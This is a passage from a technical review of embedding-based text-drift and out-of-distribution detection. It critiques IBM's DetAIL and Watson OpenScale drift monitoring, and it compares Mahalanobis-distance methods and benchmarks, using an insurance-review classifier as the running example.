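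The method depends only on the order of the scores, so any scaling that preserves the order leaves the flags unchanged. Dividing by 768, taking exponentials or choosing a different minimum and maximum makes no difference, provided the same formula applies to held-out and production texts. With a quantile threshold, summing a given reconstruction error instead of averaging it would also leave the flags unchanged. Changing the weight of the KL term could change them, because it can change the order of the texts.

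The held-out reviews must not be used in training. A mixture with more than two million parameters can fit its training reviews more closely than new ones, so a threshold based on the training reviews would be too strict and would push the false-alarm rate above the intended 5%. Very low rates also need many held-out reviews. For a rate of 0.1%, $m$ must be at least 999, because with fewer reviews the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list.

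Commercial and open-source tools set thresholds in much this way. IBM's *Embedding drift evaluation metric* (2025), the documentation for a later IBM product, describes an autoencoder fitted to baseline embeddings. The product computes cosine and Euclidean distances for the autoencoder's output, sets the outlier threshold from their distribution, and reports the percentage of records beyond it. Evidently AI's *Embeddings drift parameters* describes a monitoring library that applies the same idea to batches. By default, for sets of up to 1,000 texts, the library reports drift if the distance between the production and reference embeddings exceeds the 95th percentile of the distances it computes within the reference data.

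Setting the threshold at a quantile controls the false-alarm rate, but it can't correct a score that ranks texts badly. Suppose the VAE had collapsed, so that its reconstruction error measured distance from the overall average. In the two-dimensional picture, 95% of insurance reviews lie within about 3.8 of the average at (0, 0), so the threshold would be about 3.8. A lukewarm dress review at (0, 3) would pass, although the density there is about 330 times lower than at the centre of either cloud. A two-component Gaussian mixture with the same false-alarm rate would flag it.

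## What DetAIL's tests show

Madaan and colleagues tested each version of DetAIL with two training sets, film reviews from IMDB and the insurance reviews. Each time, they held back part of the training set as undrifted text and took drifted text from five other datasets. A perfect detector would pass all the held-back text and flag all the drifted text.

The datasets range in size from 1,000 restaurant reviews to the 127,600 news articles in AG News, which supplied the sentence about parents and bad sleep. The others contain 50,000 film reviews, 44,900 insurance reviews, 23,000 reviews of women's clothing and 1,700 Yelp reviews.

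### "Stratified accuracy" is balanced accuracy

Madaan and colleagues propose what they call a new metric, stratified accuracy. Suppose a detector passes $C_{\text{in}}$ of $N_{\text{in}}$ undrifted texts and flags $C_{\text{out}}$ of $N_{\text{out}}$ drifted ones. The metric is the left side of this equation, and dividing its numerator and denominator by $N_{\text{out}}$ gives the right side:

$$\frac{C_{\text{in}}\,\dfrac{N_{\text{out}}}{N_{\text{in}}} + C_{\text{out}}}{2\,N_{\text{out}}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{C_{\text{in}}}{N_{\text{in}}} + \frac{C_{\text{out}}}{N_{\text{out}}}\right)$$

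The right side is balanced accuracy, the mean of the share of undrifted texts passed and the share of drifted texts flagged. "Stratified" refers only to the data split, which held back the same percentage of each class. The held-out insurance reviews therefore have the same mix of favourable and unfavourable as the training reviews.

Balanced accuracy suits datasets of such different sizes. With 9,000 held-out insurance reviews and 1,000 restaurant reviews, a detector that never raised an alarm would have 90% ordinary accuracy but 50% balanced accuracy.

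The drawback is that the mean hides which kind of error a detector makes, and in production the two kinds are rarely equally common. Take again a day on which 10,000 texts arrive and 1% of them have drifted. All three detectors below have a balanced accuracy of 95%:

| Drifted texts flagged | Undrifted texts passed | Correct alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 90 | 0 |
| 95% | 95% | 95 | 495 |
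| 100% | 90% | 100 | 990 |

Anyone who has to read the alarms would prefer the first detector, which misses ten drifted texts but raises no false alarms. Only one in eleven of the third detector's alarms is correct. Madaan and colleagues report the mean but not the two shares.

### The results

The table gives balanced accuracy in percent, with the inference time in minutes in brackets.

| Training text | Drifted text | Word2Vec | BERT + mixture | Sentence transformer + VAE |
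|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film | News | 94.8 (0.8) | 99.8 (60) | 99.2 (2.5) |
| Film | Yelp | 99.0 (0.05) | 99.9 (1) | 99.1 (0.5) |
| Film | Clothing | 76.5 (0.17) | 99.9 (15) | 99.9 (2.5) |
| Film | Restaurant | 96.8 (0.017) | 99.6 (0.5) | 94.8 (0.05) |
| Film | Insurance | 85.4 (0.34) | 87.7 (30) | 99.1 (5) |
| Insurance | News | 61.9 (0.5) | 96.5 (60) | 94.7 (2.5) |
| Insurance | Yelp | 58.3 (0.1) | 98.4 (1) | 99.0 (0.5) |
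| Insurance | Clothing | 60.7 (0.2) | 98.4 (15) | 96.2 (2.5) |
| Insurance | Restaurant | 69.9 (0.017) | 80.6 (0.5) | 81.6 (0.05) |
| Insurance | Film | 58.2 (0.85) | 50.3 (36) | 98.6 (24) |

Madaan and colleagues chose the VAE version for deployment because it had the best combined results on accuracy and time. Its accuracy averages 96.2% over the ten rows, against 91.1% for the mixture version and 76.1% for Word2Vec. However, the mixture version scores higher than the VAE version in six of the rows, and its average is lower only because of the two rows that pair films with insurance. Without those two, the mixture version averages 96.6% and the VAE version 95.6%.

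The VAE's advantage in speed is more consistent. The mixture version took between 1.5 and 24 times as long, probably because it computes its embeddings with BERT. Scoring an embedding under eight components with full covariances takes about $8 \times 768^2$, or 4.7 million, multiplications. BERT applies the roughly 85 million weights in its layers to every token, so computing the embedding takes up nearly all of the work. A mixture fitted to the sentence transformer's embeddings would probably run about as fast as the VAE.

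### Why the mixture passed film reviews

After training on insurance reviews, the mixture version scored 50.3% on film reviews, about what a detector would score by ignoring its input. It scored 98.386% on Yelp, so the share of held-out insurance reviews it passed and the share of Yelp reviews it flagged add up to 196.8%. Neither share can exceed 100%, so it must have passed at least 96.8% of the insurance reviews. If Madaan and colleagues kept the same fitted mixture and threshold for all five insurance rows, which they don't state, it would also have passed at least that share in the film row. The two shares in that row add up to only 100.5%, so it would have flagged at most 3.8% of the film reviews and treated the rest as ordinary insurance reviews.

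In the reverse direction, with film reviews as the training text, the same method scored 87.7%. Madaan and colleagues don't test any explanation for the failure or for the difference between the two directions, but several are possible.

One is length. The sentence-transformer version took about four times as long per film review as per insurance review. This suggests the film reviews are much longer, although the BERT version took about the same time for both. Averaging more token vectors cancels out more of their variation, so the embeddings of long texts can bunch near the centre of the space, where a mixture fitted to shorter texts has high density.

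A made-up example with one coordinate shows how this could produce the asymmetry. The token values are independent and have a standard deviation of 1. Insurance reviews have 25 tokens, so their averages are centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Film reviews have 225 tokens, and their averages are centred on 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.067. A detector that fits a normal distribution to the insurance reviews, with its threshold set to flag 5% of them, flags anything more than 0.39 from 0, which is practically none of the film reviews. A detector fitted to the film reviews in the same way flags anything more than 0.13 from 0.1, which is 56% of the insurance reviews. The balanced accuracies are about 47% and 76% respectively. Tokens in a real review are far from independent, so the true effect would be weaker, and only an experiment could show whether it is strong enough to explain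 the asymmetry. An easy experiment would be to cut the film reviews to the length of the insurance reviews and score them again.

The 50.3% could also result from how the scores were scaled. If Madaan and colleagues used min-max scaling, a single very unusual film review could have pushed all the other scores above the threshold, in which case the 50.3% would not be evidence about the mixture.

Alternatively, the threshold may have been too lenient for this pair. Film reviews could score consistently worse than insurance reviews and still all pass. The AUROC would then be high, and a stricter threshold would fix the problem. Balanced accuracy at one threshold can't distinguish this case from a mixture that ranks the texts at random.

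Word2Vec has a similar asymmetry, with 85.4% in one direction and 58.2% in the other. A likely cause here is vocabulary, since Word2Vec has no vectors for words absent from its training text. Film reviews cover many subjects, so a model trained on them probably has vectors for most insurance words, but a model trained on insurance reviews lacks many film words. This would also help explain why Word2Vec does badly in all five insurance rows.

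### Why restaurant reviews were hard

The two density models score 80.6% and 81.6% when the training text is insurance and the drifted text is restaurant reviews. This difference is too small to rank them, because with only 1,000 restaurant reviews, chance alone moves each score by most of a percentage point. If we again assume a fixed threshold, each model misses more than a third of the restaurant reviews.

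The same problem occurred with two different embeddings and two different density models, so the cause is probably the texts. "Terrible service, and nobody apologised" could be a complaint about a waiter or a claims department. When the training text was film reviews, in which complaints about service are rarer, the two versions scored 99.6% and 94.8% on the same restaurant reviews.

Two other results don't fit this explanation well. Word2Vec's best score on the five drifted datasets was 69.9%, on restaurant reviews after training on insurance. The density models also did well on Yelp, which hosts reviews of local businesses, many of them restaurants. Madaan and colleagues describe their Yelp dataset as informal film reviews, which is probably a mistake. If the description is correct, all three detectors scored 99% by flagging film reviews as unlike the film reviews they were trained on,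 presumably because of differences in style or length.

The detector's failure to flag some restaurant reviews may not matter much, because a sentiment classifier trained on insurance reviews could well label "Terrible service, and nobody apologised" correctly. But Madaan and colleagues did not run the classifier on any of the drifted datasets, so their tests don't show whether it would have labelled the missed texts correctly.

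### Too many differences at once

Madaan and colleagues report results for the VAE only on sentence-transformer embeddings and for the mixture only on averaged BERT vectors, so the 48-point gap between the two versions on film reviews could come from the embedding or the density model. The versions also differ in how they scale the scores and probably in whether they remove stop words. Separating these effects would require experiments that vary one part at a time.

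The news articles used as drifted texts differ from the insurance reviews in length, grammar and source website as well as subject. A detector that responded only to length could do well in several rows, and the tests include no baseline, such as a word count, that would reveal this. The held-out reviews are also about as easy to pass as real text can be, because they are a random part of the same collection. Insurance reviews from another website or year would have been a harder test of the false-alarm rate.

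Madaan and colleagues describe text drift mainly as change over time, as people start to use new words, constructions and styles. They conclude that their approach can detect drift "in very early stages", so that a team can retrain its classifier when needed rather than on a schedule. But none of the ten comparisons involves time, and in each one the drifted text comes entirely from another dataset. To test early detection, one could fit the detector to the insurance reviews up to some date and score the later ones month by month. A test of the retraining claim would also need to measure how much accuracy the classifier loses as the scores fall, because Arora, Huang and He found that a detector can separate two sets of reviews almost perfectly even when the classifier is slightly more accurate on the new set.

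DetAIL describes telling a drifted text from a rephrased one as the main technical challenge, but its tests contain no rephrased texts.

### DetAIL in Watson OpenScale

In the deployment that Madaan and colleagues describe, a customer trains a text classifier in Watson Studio and deploys it with Watson Machine Learning, two other IBM products. OpenScale then monitors incoming texts in real time and shows whether each one has drifted, which words contributed, and how its grammar compares with that of the training texts.

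To find the words that contributed, DetAIL hides each one in turn and scores the rest of the sentence again. If $s$ is the similarity score of the whole sentence and $s_i$ the score without word $i$, then the word's contribution to drift is

$$h_i = s_i - s$$

For the sentence about bad sleep, Madaan and colleagues identify "parents" and "sleep" as words responsible for the drift, but their numbers give little support for this. Hiding "parents" raises the similarity score by only 0.017, from 0.881 to 0.898, and hiding "sleep" raises it by 0.011. The largest rise, 0.028, comes from hiding "its", which is surely a common word in insurance reviews. All three changes leave the score well below the threshold of 0.995. Hiding "least" has by far the largest effect, but it lowers the score to 0.725. The sentence's overall topic probably caused the flag, and hiding one word leaves most of that topic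 in place.

The grammatical statistics compare patterns of parts of speech. One pattern in the sentence, an adverb followed by a noun phrase and a verb, has a likelihood of 0.37% in the training text, and Madaan and colleagues treat it as new. Other statistics cover the kinds of names that appear in the texts and their grammatical roles. An engineer can use all these statistics to help describe how two datasets differ, but not to explain why the VAE gave a sentence a low score, because the drift score doesn't use them.

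Madaan and colleagues give no results from production, such as how many alarms customers received or how many were correct. They say they can't show sentences from client data because of confidentiality, so the system had probably processed some client data.

### What IBM offers now

IBM's documentation makes it doubtful that DetAIL ever became a standard feature. IBM's undated *Frequently asked questions* page states that OpenScale "cannot detect drift in text-based models as of now". That statement may describe only the older drift monitor, which, according to IBM's *Configuring drift evaluations in Watson OpenScale*, works only on structured data (tables with named columns, such as customer age and premium).

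In June 2023, a few months after DetAIL appeared at the AAAI conference, IBM introduced a second generation of drift monitoring, called drift v2. The release notes in IBM's *What's new and changed in Watson OpenScale* list three metrics, none of which concerns embeddings. In October 2025, in later notes under the same title, IBM told users of the older monitor to switch to drift v2 because it would remove the older monitor in version 5.3 of its data platform.

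A customer can use drift v2 with a text classifier but must first analyse the training data in a notebook, according to IBM's *Configuring drift v2 evaluations*. Output drift, one of the metrics in IBM's *Drift v2 evaluations* (2024), compares the class probabilities that the classifier gives to training and production data. It can miss a complete change of subject, because a month of dress reviews with the usual mix of praise and complaint could produce nearly the same probabilities as a month of insurance reviews.

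Another metric, model quality drift, estimates whether the classifier's accuracy has dropped, which DetAIL's tests leave open. IBM's software trains a second model to predict, from the inputs and the class probabilities, whether the classifier is right. It then compares the accuracy that this model predicts for production data with the classifier's accuracy on the training data. This requires no labels for the production data, but the second model learned from the same training data as the classifier, so its predictions are least trustworthy on the unfamiliar inputs that matter most.

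The metric most similar to DetAIL is embedding drift, the autoencoder-based metric from the previous section. IBM restricts it to English and to generative AI, meaning prompts sent to a large language model. Text classification is a permitted task, so an insurer that asks a language model to sort its reviews could use embedding drift, but an insurer with a conventional sentiment classifier, like the one in DetAIL's demonstration, could not. The customer also has to supply the embeddings, and so has to make the choice that Madaan and colleagues made for their users.

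Embedding drift gives one percentage for a whole set of records, while DetAIL gives a result for each text. IBM's *Evaluating AI models* lists one day as the default interval between drift v2 evaluations for models that answer requests as they arrive. A daily check is slow for stopping a single bad prediction, but it should be enough to notice that someone has connected the wrong review form.

For prompts, drift v2 also has an input metadata drift metric. IBM's *Input metadata drift evaluation metric* (2025) describes a score from 0 to 1 for changes in the input text's character, word, token and sentence counts, and in average and total lengths. These measurements don't capture meaning, so they would miss a shift from insurance reviews to dress reviews of the same length. They would still be a useful baseline for tests like DetAIL's, because any detector built on embeddings ought to beat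 them.

Finally, unlike DetAIL, IBM's metric for generative AI uses a baseline built from production records, and the customer chooses how many to use. This makes sense for a language model whose training text the customer has never seen, but the metric can then detect only changes after the baseline period. If the clothing shop's form feeds into the system from the first day, the autoencoder learns to treat dress reviews as normal.

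## Gaussian distances on classifier embeddings

DetAIL's mixture ignores the labels, so expectation-maximisation has to work out which cloud each review came from. A team with a labelled training set can skip that step. It can fit one normal distribution per class, with a separate centre for each class and a single covariance matrix that all the classes share:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} z_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^\top$$

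Here $n_c$ is the number of training texts with label $c$. Fitting the model requires no iteration and no choice of the number of components. For two labels and 768 dimensions, the model has 296,832 parameters, about an eighth as many as a mixture with eight full covariances.

### From log-density to distance

Taking the logarithm of the normal density from DetAIL's mixture gives, for class $c$ and an embedding $z$,

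$$\log \mathcal N(z;\mu_c,\Sigma) = -\tfrac12 (z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c) - \tfrac12\log|\Sigma| - \tfrac d2\log 2\pi$$

The last two terms are the same for every text and every class, because the classes share $\Sigma$, so only the first term affects the ranking. It is minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance. The drift score can therefore be the squared distance to the nearest class centre:

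$$s(x) = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, credit this score to a 2018 paper by Lee and colleagues, who used it on image classifiers.

So far, the clouds in the two-dimensional picture have been round, so Mahalanobis and Euclidean distance have been identical. Suppose instead that insurance reviews vary much less in subject (the vertical axis, with a standard deviation of 0.25) than in strength of opinion (the horizontal axis, with a standard deviation of 1). The favourable centre is still at (2, 0). An ecstatic insurance review is at (4, 0), and a favourable dress review is at (2, 1).

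| Review | Euclidean distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ecstatic insurance review | 2 | 2² / 1 = 4 |
| Dress review | 1 | 1² / 0.0625 = 16 |

The ecstatic insurance review is more unusual than the dress review by Euclidean distance, but the dress review is more unusual by Mahalanobis distance. The Gaussian density is about 400 times lower at the dress review than at the insurance review. About 13.5% of favourable insurance reviews have a Mahalanobis distance at least as large as the ecstatic review's, but only 0.03% have one at least as large as the dress review's.

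### Estimating the covariance from few texts

The score uses the inverse of the covariance, which magnifies errors in the smallest variances. With 384 dimensions and two labels, inverting the matrix takes at least 386 training texts, and the result is unreliable until there are many more. One sign of this is that the average squared distance of the training texts from their own class centres always equals the number of dimensions, however few texts there are:

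$$\frac1n\sum_i (z_i-\mu_{y_i})^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z_i-\mu_{y_i}) = \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma) = d$$

New texts from the same distribution have a higher average squared Mahalanobis distance than the training texts. If the embeddings are normally distributed and the team has 1,000 training reviews, the training reviews average 384 but new insurance reviews average about 630. A threshold based on the training reviews would flag nearly all of the new ones. With 44,900 training reviews, the new ones average about 387, so the gap almost disappears.

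Held-out reviews can correct the threshold but not the ranking. The usual remedy for the noisy inverse is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance with a round one:

$$\Sigma_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\Sigma + \lambda\,\bar v\, I$$

Here $\bar v$ is the average variance per dimension and $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 1$ the score ranks texts by Euclidean distance. Suppose the average variance is 1, but the estimate for one direction is only 0.001 because the few training texts happen to have similar values there. If a new review is 0.5 from the mean in that direction, this adds 250 to its squared distance at $\lambda = 0$, but only about 2.5 at $\lambda = 0.1$. The drawback is that the variance in that direction may really be that small, in which case shrinkage weakens the best available indicator of drift. Held-out log-likelihood can guide the choice of $\lambda$, as it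 can for the number of mixture components.

In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) uses a method similar to shrinkage, adding 0.001 to every variance. His detector has nine standardised features and at least 200 reference texts, so the addition is a small precaution. On the deployed DetAIL's embeddings, whose average variance is at most 0.0026, the same addition would be more than a third of the average variance.

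### Fine-tuned transformers in 2021

Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, tested the score on dialogue systems, where a classifier assigns each request to an intent, such as transferring money, and should reject requests that match none. They used three datasets. CLINC150 has 15,000 training queries with 150 intents, plus 1,000 test queries outside all of them. ROSTD has 30,000 training queries with 12 intents, and its OOD queries are mostly subjective, vague or over-emotional. SNIPS has seven intents and no OOD queries, so they repeatedly picked a random set of intents covering about three quarters of the data and treated the rest as unknown.

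Their main encoder was RoBERTa, a variant of BERT pretrained on more varied data. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) to predict the intents. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over ten runs. The "Confidence" drift score is 1 minus the classifier's highest class probability. The likelihood ratio compares a language model trained on the ordinary queries with another trained on a noisy copy of them.

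| Detector | CLINC150 | ROSTD | SNIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts, confidence | 91.5 | 94.2 | 92.4 |
| Likelihood ratio | 91.4 | 97.7 | 83.5 |
| Convolutional network, confidence | 94.1 | 95.2 | 93.7 |
| Convolutional network, Mahalanobis | 95.2 | 98.1 | 87.1 |
| RoBERTa, confidence | 97.1 | 99.3 | 95.3 |
| RoBERTa, Mahalanobis | 98.4 | 99.8 | 97.6 |

On CLINC150, replacing RoBERTa's confidence with Mahalanobis distance raises AUROC by only 1.3 points, but it cuts the false-alarm rate at 95% detection from 11.6% to 6.8%. The SNIPS scores varied so much between splits that the 2.3-point gap is weak evidence of a difference. The convolutional network did worse on SNIPS with Mahalanobis distance than with confidence, so the distance doesn't help with every embedding.

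Podolskiy and colleagues report that Mahalanobis distance also beat Euclidean distance by a wide margin. They attribute this to correlations between the coordinates, which Euclidean distance ignores. The fine-tuned embeddings suit the Gaussian model well. On CLINC150, the class centres are nearly perpendicular to one another and almost equal in length, and queries have an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the centre of their class.

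They then reduced the training set and compared variants of the distance. The reduction did less harm to the results of the marginal Mahalanobis distance, which ignores the labels and uses a single centre for all the training queries. CLINC150 has only 100 training queries per intent, so with a tenth of the data each class centre would be an average of ten queries, while the overall centre would still be an average of 1,500.

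Distillation, in which developers train a small network to imitate a larger one, left the results with Mahalanobis distance about the same but made the confidence scores worse. The stable results with Mahalanobis distance are useful when the detector has to run on modest hardware. The remaining errors were mostly requests close in meaning to a known intent. For example, CLINC150 has an intent for sending a text message, and the detector accepted a request to read one.

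### Distances from twelve layers

Fine-tuning for intents requires labels, which Xu, Ren and colleagues (2021) did not use in *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers*. They had to choose which of BERT's twelve layers to take the embedding from. When the training texts were film-review sentences and the OOD texts came from four unrelated collections, the vector of BERT's special first token gave an AUROC of 92.7% at the top layer and 62.6% at the second. On CLINC150, averaged token vectors worked best at the bottom layer, where they reached only 64.6%.

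They therefore used all the layers. For each layer $\ell$ they computed one centre and one covariance from all the training texts, which gives every text twelve squared Mahalanobis distances $M_1, \dots, M_{12}$. A one-class support vector machine, a method that learns a boundary around a single set of data, then finds weights $w_\ell$ and a limit $R^2$ such that most training texts satisfy

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{12} w_\ell\, M_\ell(x) \le R^2$$

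With RoBERTa, this method reached 99.8% on the film-review sentences and 78.6% on CLINC150. Euclidean distance, which ignores covariance, reached 99.5% and 56.9%. Mahalanobis distance therefore added only 0.3 points on the film reviews, where the OOD texts came from other collections, but 21.7 points on CLINC150, where they were requests in the same style with unfamiliar intents.

Xu and colleagues also trained RoBERTa further without labels, first to fill in hidden words in the training queries and then to distinguish those queries from sentences in Wikipedia and books. This raised the CLINC150 result to 84.4%, still far below the 98.4% that Podolskiy and colleagues reached with labels.

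The encoders in both studies date from 2018 and 2019, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current embeddings perform. But researchers still build on the same distance. *AP-OOD* (2026) derives a new text detector by splitting the Mahalanobis distance of averaged token embeddings into separate directions.

### Whether to fine-tune the encoder

A sentiment classifier needs only the horizontal axis of the two-dimensional picture. Fine-tuning trains the network to separate favourable from unfavourable reviews, but not to preserve the difference between reviews of insurance and reviews of dresses. The network may therefore lose the information that would reveal drift.

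Merely compressing the vertical axis would do no harm. If an invertible matrix $A$ transforms every embedding, the centres and the covariance change with it and the distance stays the same:

$$(Az-A\mu)^\top (A\Sigma A^\top)^{-1}(Az-A\mu) = (z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

If fine-tuning shrank all vertical coordinates to a hundredth of their size, the dress review's Mahalanobis distance would stay the same, although estimating the covariance with shrinkage could make the review harder to detect. Detection also suffers when the network moves the dress review among the insurance reviews, and using a different distance can't fix that.

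*Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) compares frozen RoBERTa, as released, with versions fine-tuned for ten epochs (passes through the training texts). *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar comparison for BERT on CLINC150, and *Detecting out-of-distribution text using topological features of transformer-based language models* (Pollano, Chaudhuri and Simmons, 2023) reports one for BERT on news. All the results below are for text and are AUROCs in percent, computed from distances to class centres.

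| Training text | OOD text | Frozen | Fine-tuned | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs from RTE | 100.0 | 94.5 | Uppaal and colleagues |
| IMDB film reviews | SST-2 film-review sentences | 99.6 | 89.3 | Uppaal and colleagues |
| Some news categories | Other news categories | 55.0 | 87.7 | Uppaal and colleagues |
| CLINC150 intents | Requests outside them | 75.5 | 97.9 | Ren and colleagues |
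| Politics and entertainment news | IMDB film reviews | 79.9 | 81.4 | Pollano and colleagues |

Frozen RoBERTa embeddings detected OOD texts better than fine-tuned ones in the two comparisons where those texts came from another collection, but fine-tuned embeddings were clearly better when the OOD texts were new classes from the same source. In the second row, a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary film reviews would miss 0.4% of the OOD sentences with the frozen model and 61.8% with the fine-tuned one.

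Uppaal and colleagues measured how fine-tuning changes RoBERTa's embeddings of IMDB film reviews. In the frozen model, the centres of the positive and negative reviews are 0.6 degrees apart, while the average review is 6 degrees from the centre of its class. All the reviews form one tight cluster, so text from elsewhere stands out, but knowing the labels barely helps to detect it. After one epoch of fine-tuning, the centres are 87 degrees apart and the average review is 22 degrees from the centre of its class. The fine-tuned network maps unfamiliar text towards the known classes and often places it between their clusters.

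Detection of text from other collections gets worse as fine-tuning continues. In one run that combined fine-tuning on the newsgroup posts with extra language-model training on them, the AUROC for distinguishing them from RTE text fell from 95.5% after one epoch to 91.9% after ten. Uppaal and colleagues suggest stopping early as a compromise. They also tried keeping RoBERTa frozen and training only a final classification layer, which reached 61% accuracy, compared with 86% for full fine-tuning. A team that wants both accurate labels and frozen embeddings will probably have to run two encoders.

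Differences in text length could explain the 99.6%, which weakens the case for frozen embeddings. *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (Baran et al., 2023) reports an average of 231 words per text in IMDB and fewer than 10 in SST-2. Both datasets are about films, so subject matter can't explain the result. Saghir tested the effect of length by comparing OOD and ordinary texts only within the same length ranges. One detector's AUROC on spam messages fell from 91.9% to 53.0%, but a Mahalanobis-type distance on the same task went from 82.8% to 84.8%, so length doesn't explain every good result. His detectors use changes between a language model's layers, and none of these studies ran the same check on the IMDB comparison.

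The other is the last row of the table, where frozen BERT was far from perfect even on film reviews after training on news. Pollano and colleagues used the vector of BERT's first token, which BERT's developers say is not a meaningful sentence representation without fine-tuning. The covariance estimate may also have been noisy. They describe comparing each text with a validation set of 1,000 texts, and if they estimated a 768-dimensional covariance from that set, it would have been very unreliable.

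The frozen embeddings may contain information about new classes that the Gaussian score doesn't capture. On the news categories, with the same frozen RoBERTa, distance to nearby training texts gave 81.6%, while Mahalanobis distance gave 55.0%.

### Subtracting a background distance

Ren and colleagues improved the frozen result on CLINC150 without touching the encoder. They fit one more Gaussian, with centre $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, to all the training texts regardless of label, and subtract the squared distance to it:

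$$\mathrm{RMD}(z) = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c) \;-\; (z-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0)$$

This is the relative Mahalanobis distance. Apart from constants, it is a log-likelihood ratio between the nearest class and the whole training set.

Subtracting helps because a sum over hundreds of directions is noisy. Along the principal directions of the covariance, the ordinary squared distance is $\sum_j l_j^2/\lambda_j$, where $l_j$ is the text's offset in direction $j$ and $\lambda_j$ is the variance there. For normally distributed training-like text, each term averages 1, so with 768 dimensions the sum averages 768 with a standard deviation of about 39. Suppose an OOD request is five standard deviations out in one direction and ordinary in the others. Its squared distance is only 25 higher on average, which gives an AUROC of about 67%, while the one informative direction alone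 would give over 99.9%. In directions where the classes don't differ, the class Gaussians and the overall Gaussian nearly agree, so the subtraction removes most of this noise.

Relative distance raised the AUROC on CLINC150, the only text dataset in the paper, from 75.5% to 92.0% with frozen BERT, but lowered it from 97.9% to 97.6% with fine-tuned BERT. The paper's usual image test is to train a network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and use it to detect images from the ten classes of CIFAR-10. On this test, relative distance raised the AUROC from 74.9% to 81.0% for a network trained from scratch, but lowered it from 94.4% to 93.1% for a fine-tuned vision transformer.

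An insurer should be careful with this fix, because it can give a dress review and an insurance review the same score. In the picture with round clouds, both class centres and the overall centre have a vertical coordinate of 0, so the vertical terms cancel. The dress review at (2, 4) has a squared distance of 16 from the favourable centre and 16.8 from the overall Gaussian, so its relative distance is −0.8. An insurance review at (2, 0) has squared distances of 0 and 0.8, so its relative distance is also −0.8. The formula implies that with $C$ classes the relative distance depends on at most $C-1$ directions. That allows 149 directions for CLINC150, which is plenty for noticing new intents, but only one for a classifier with two labels, the direction that separates praise from complaint.

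It is also uncertain which directions in the embedding space separate OOD inputs from ordinary ones. In one of their CIFAR-100 experiments, Ren and colleagues found that OOD images differed in the 120 directions with the largest variance, while the rest added noise. Podolskiy and colleagues argue that in fine-tuned text embeddings, OOD queries should instead differ in the low-variance directions, because the training queries lie close to 150 centres and so vary mostly within about 150 dimensions. Their plots of RoBERTa embeddings show this division after fine-tuning but not before. A rule for discarding directions that works on one embedding could therefore remove the directions needed to detect OOD inputs in another.

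### Dividing by vector length

Normalising vector length is a more recent fix, and the evidence for it here comes from images. Write an embedding as $z = r u$, where $r$ is its length and $u$ a vector of length 1. Its squared distance from a class centre is

$$r^2\,u^\top\Sigma^{-1}u - 2r\,u^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$$

If the direction of $u$ is unrelated to the centre, the middle term is close to zero, and halving the length cuts the first term to a quarter. An OOD input with a short vector can therefore go undetected even if its direction is very unusual. Müller and Hein found that in many image classifiers the lengths vary much more than a Gaussian with a shared covariance would allow, and that the score follows the length closely for both ordinary and OOD images. Pictures of a single colour tend to produce short vectors, which explains why detectors often missed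 them.

To fix this, they divide every embedding by its length before computing the centres and the covariance, and do the same to each new input. They tested this on 44 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With thresholds that accept 95% of ordinary images, the average share of OOD images also accepted fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. All but three classifiers improved, and in two of those three the embedding lengths already varied about as much as a Gaussian predicts.

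For text, the benefit of dividing embeddings by their length should depend on the encoder. The encoder in the deployed DetAIL already scales its embeddings to length 1, so dividing again changes nothing. In Podolskiy and colleagues' fine-tuned RoBERTa, the class centres differ in length by less than 2%, which leaves little to correct between classes. If averaged BERT vectors get shorter as texts get longer, dividing by vector length would remove a source of missed texts, but also a possible sign of real drift. A team can check whether vector length affects its drift scores by plotting the scores of held-out texts against the lengths of their vectors.

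## Benchmarks of embeddings and detectors

*Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2026) tests every pairing of 33 embeddings and ten detectors on twelve datasets. Unlike DetAIL's tests, this design can show how much the choices of embedding and detector each matter.

The embeddings come from GloVe, BERT, three OpenAI embedding models, and three large language models (LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3 and Mistral) with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each large language model appears in three versions with different extra training. Xiao and Fan also varied how they pooled the token vectors. For BERT, they used either the average or the first token's vector. For the large language models, they used the average, a weighted average (which usually gives later tokens more weight), or the end-of-text token's vector.

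### Turning labelled datasets into tests

Few datasets come with labelled OOD texts, so Xiao and Fan adapted classification datasets. They declared some classes normal, fitted each detector to texts from those classes, and then scored further normal texts together with texts from other classes. These are five of the twelve tests:

| Dataset | Normal texts | OOD texts |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters | News about earnings and acquisitions | Other news |
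| IMDB | Positive film reviews | Negative film reviews |
| SMS | Ordinary phone messages | Spam |
| Enron | Emails from the two busiest accounts | Emails from accounts with only one email |
| DBpedia-1 | Encyclopedia entries on schools and universities | Entries on companies, artists, athletes and office-holders |

A held-out class is only a proxy for drift. The Reuters stories all come from one newswire in 1987, so the subject changes but the house style doesn't, and nothing develops over time. Enron is closer to what an engineer might see in production, because new people start writing. The IMDB test measures how well a detector separates favourable from unfavourable reviews, which the insurer would not want. The insurer's classifier was trained on both, so a detector that flagged every complaint would be useless.

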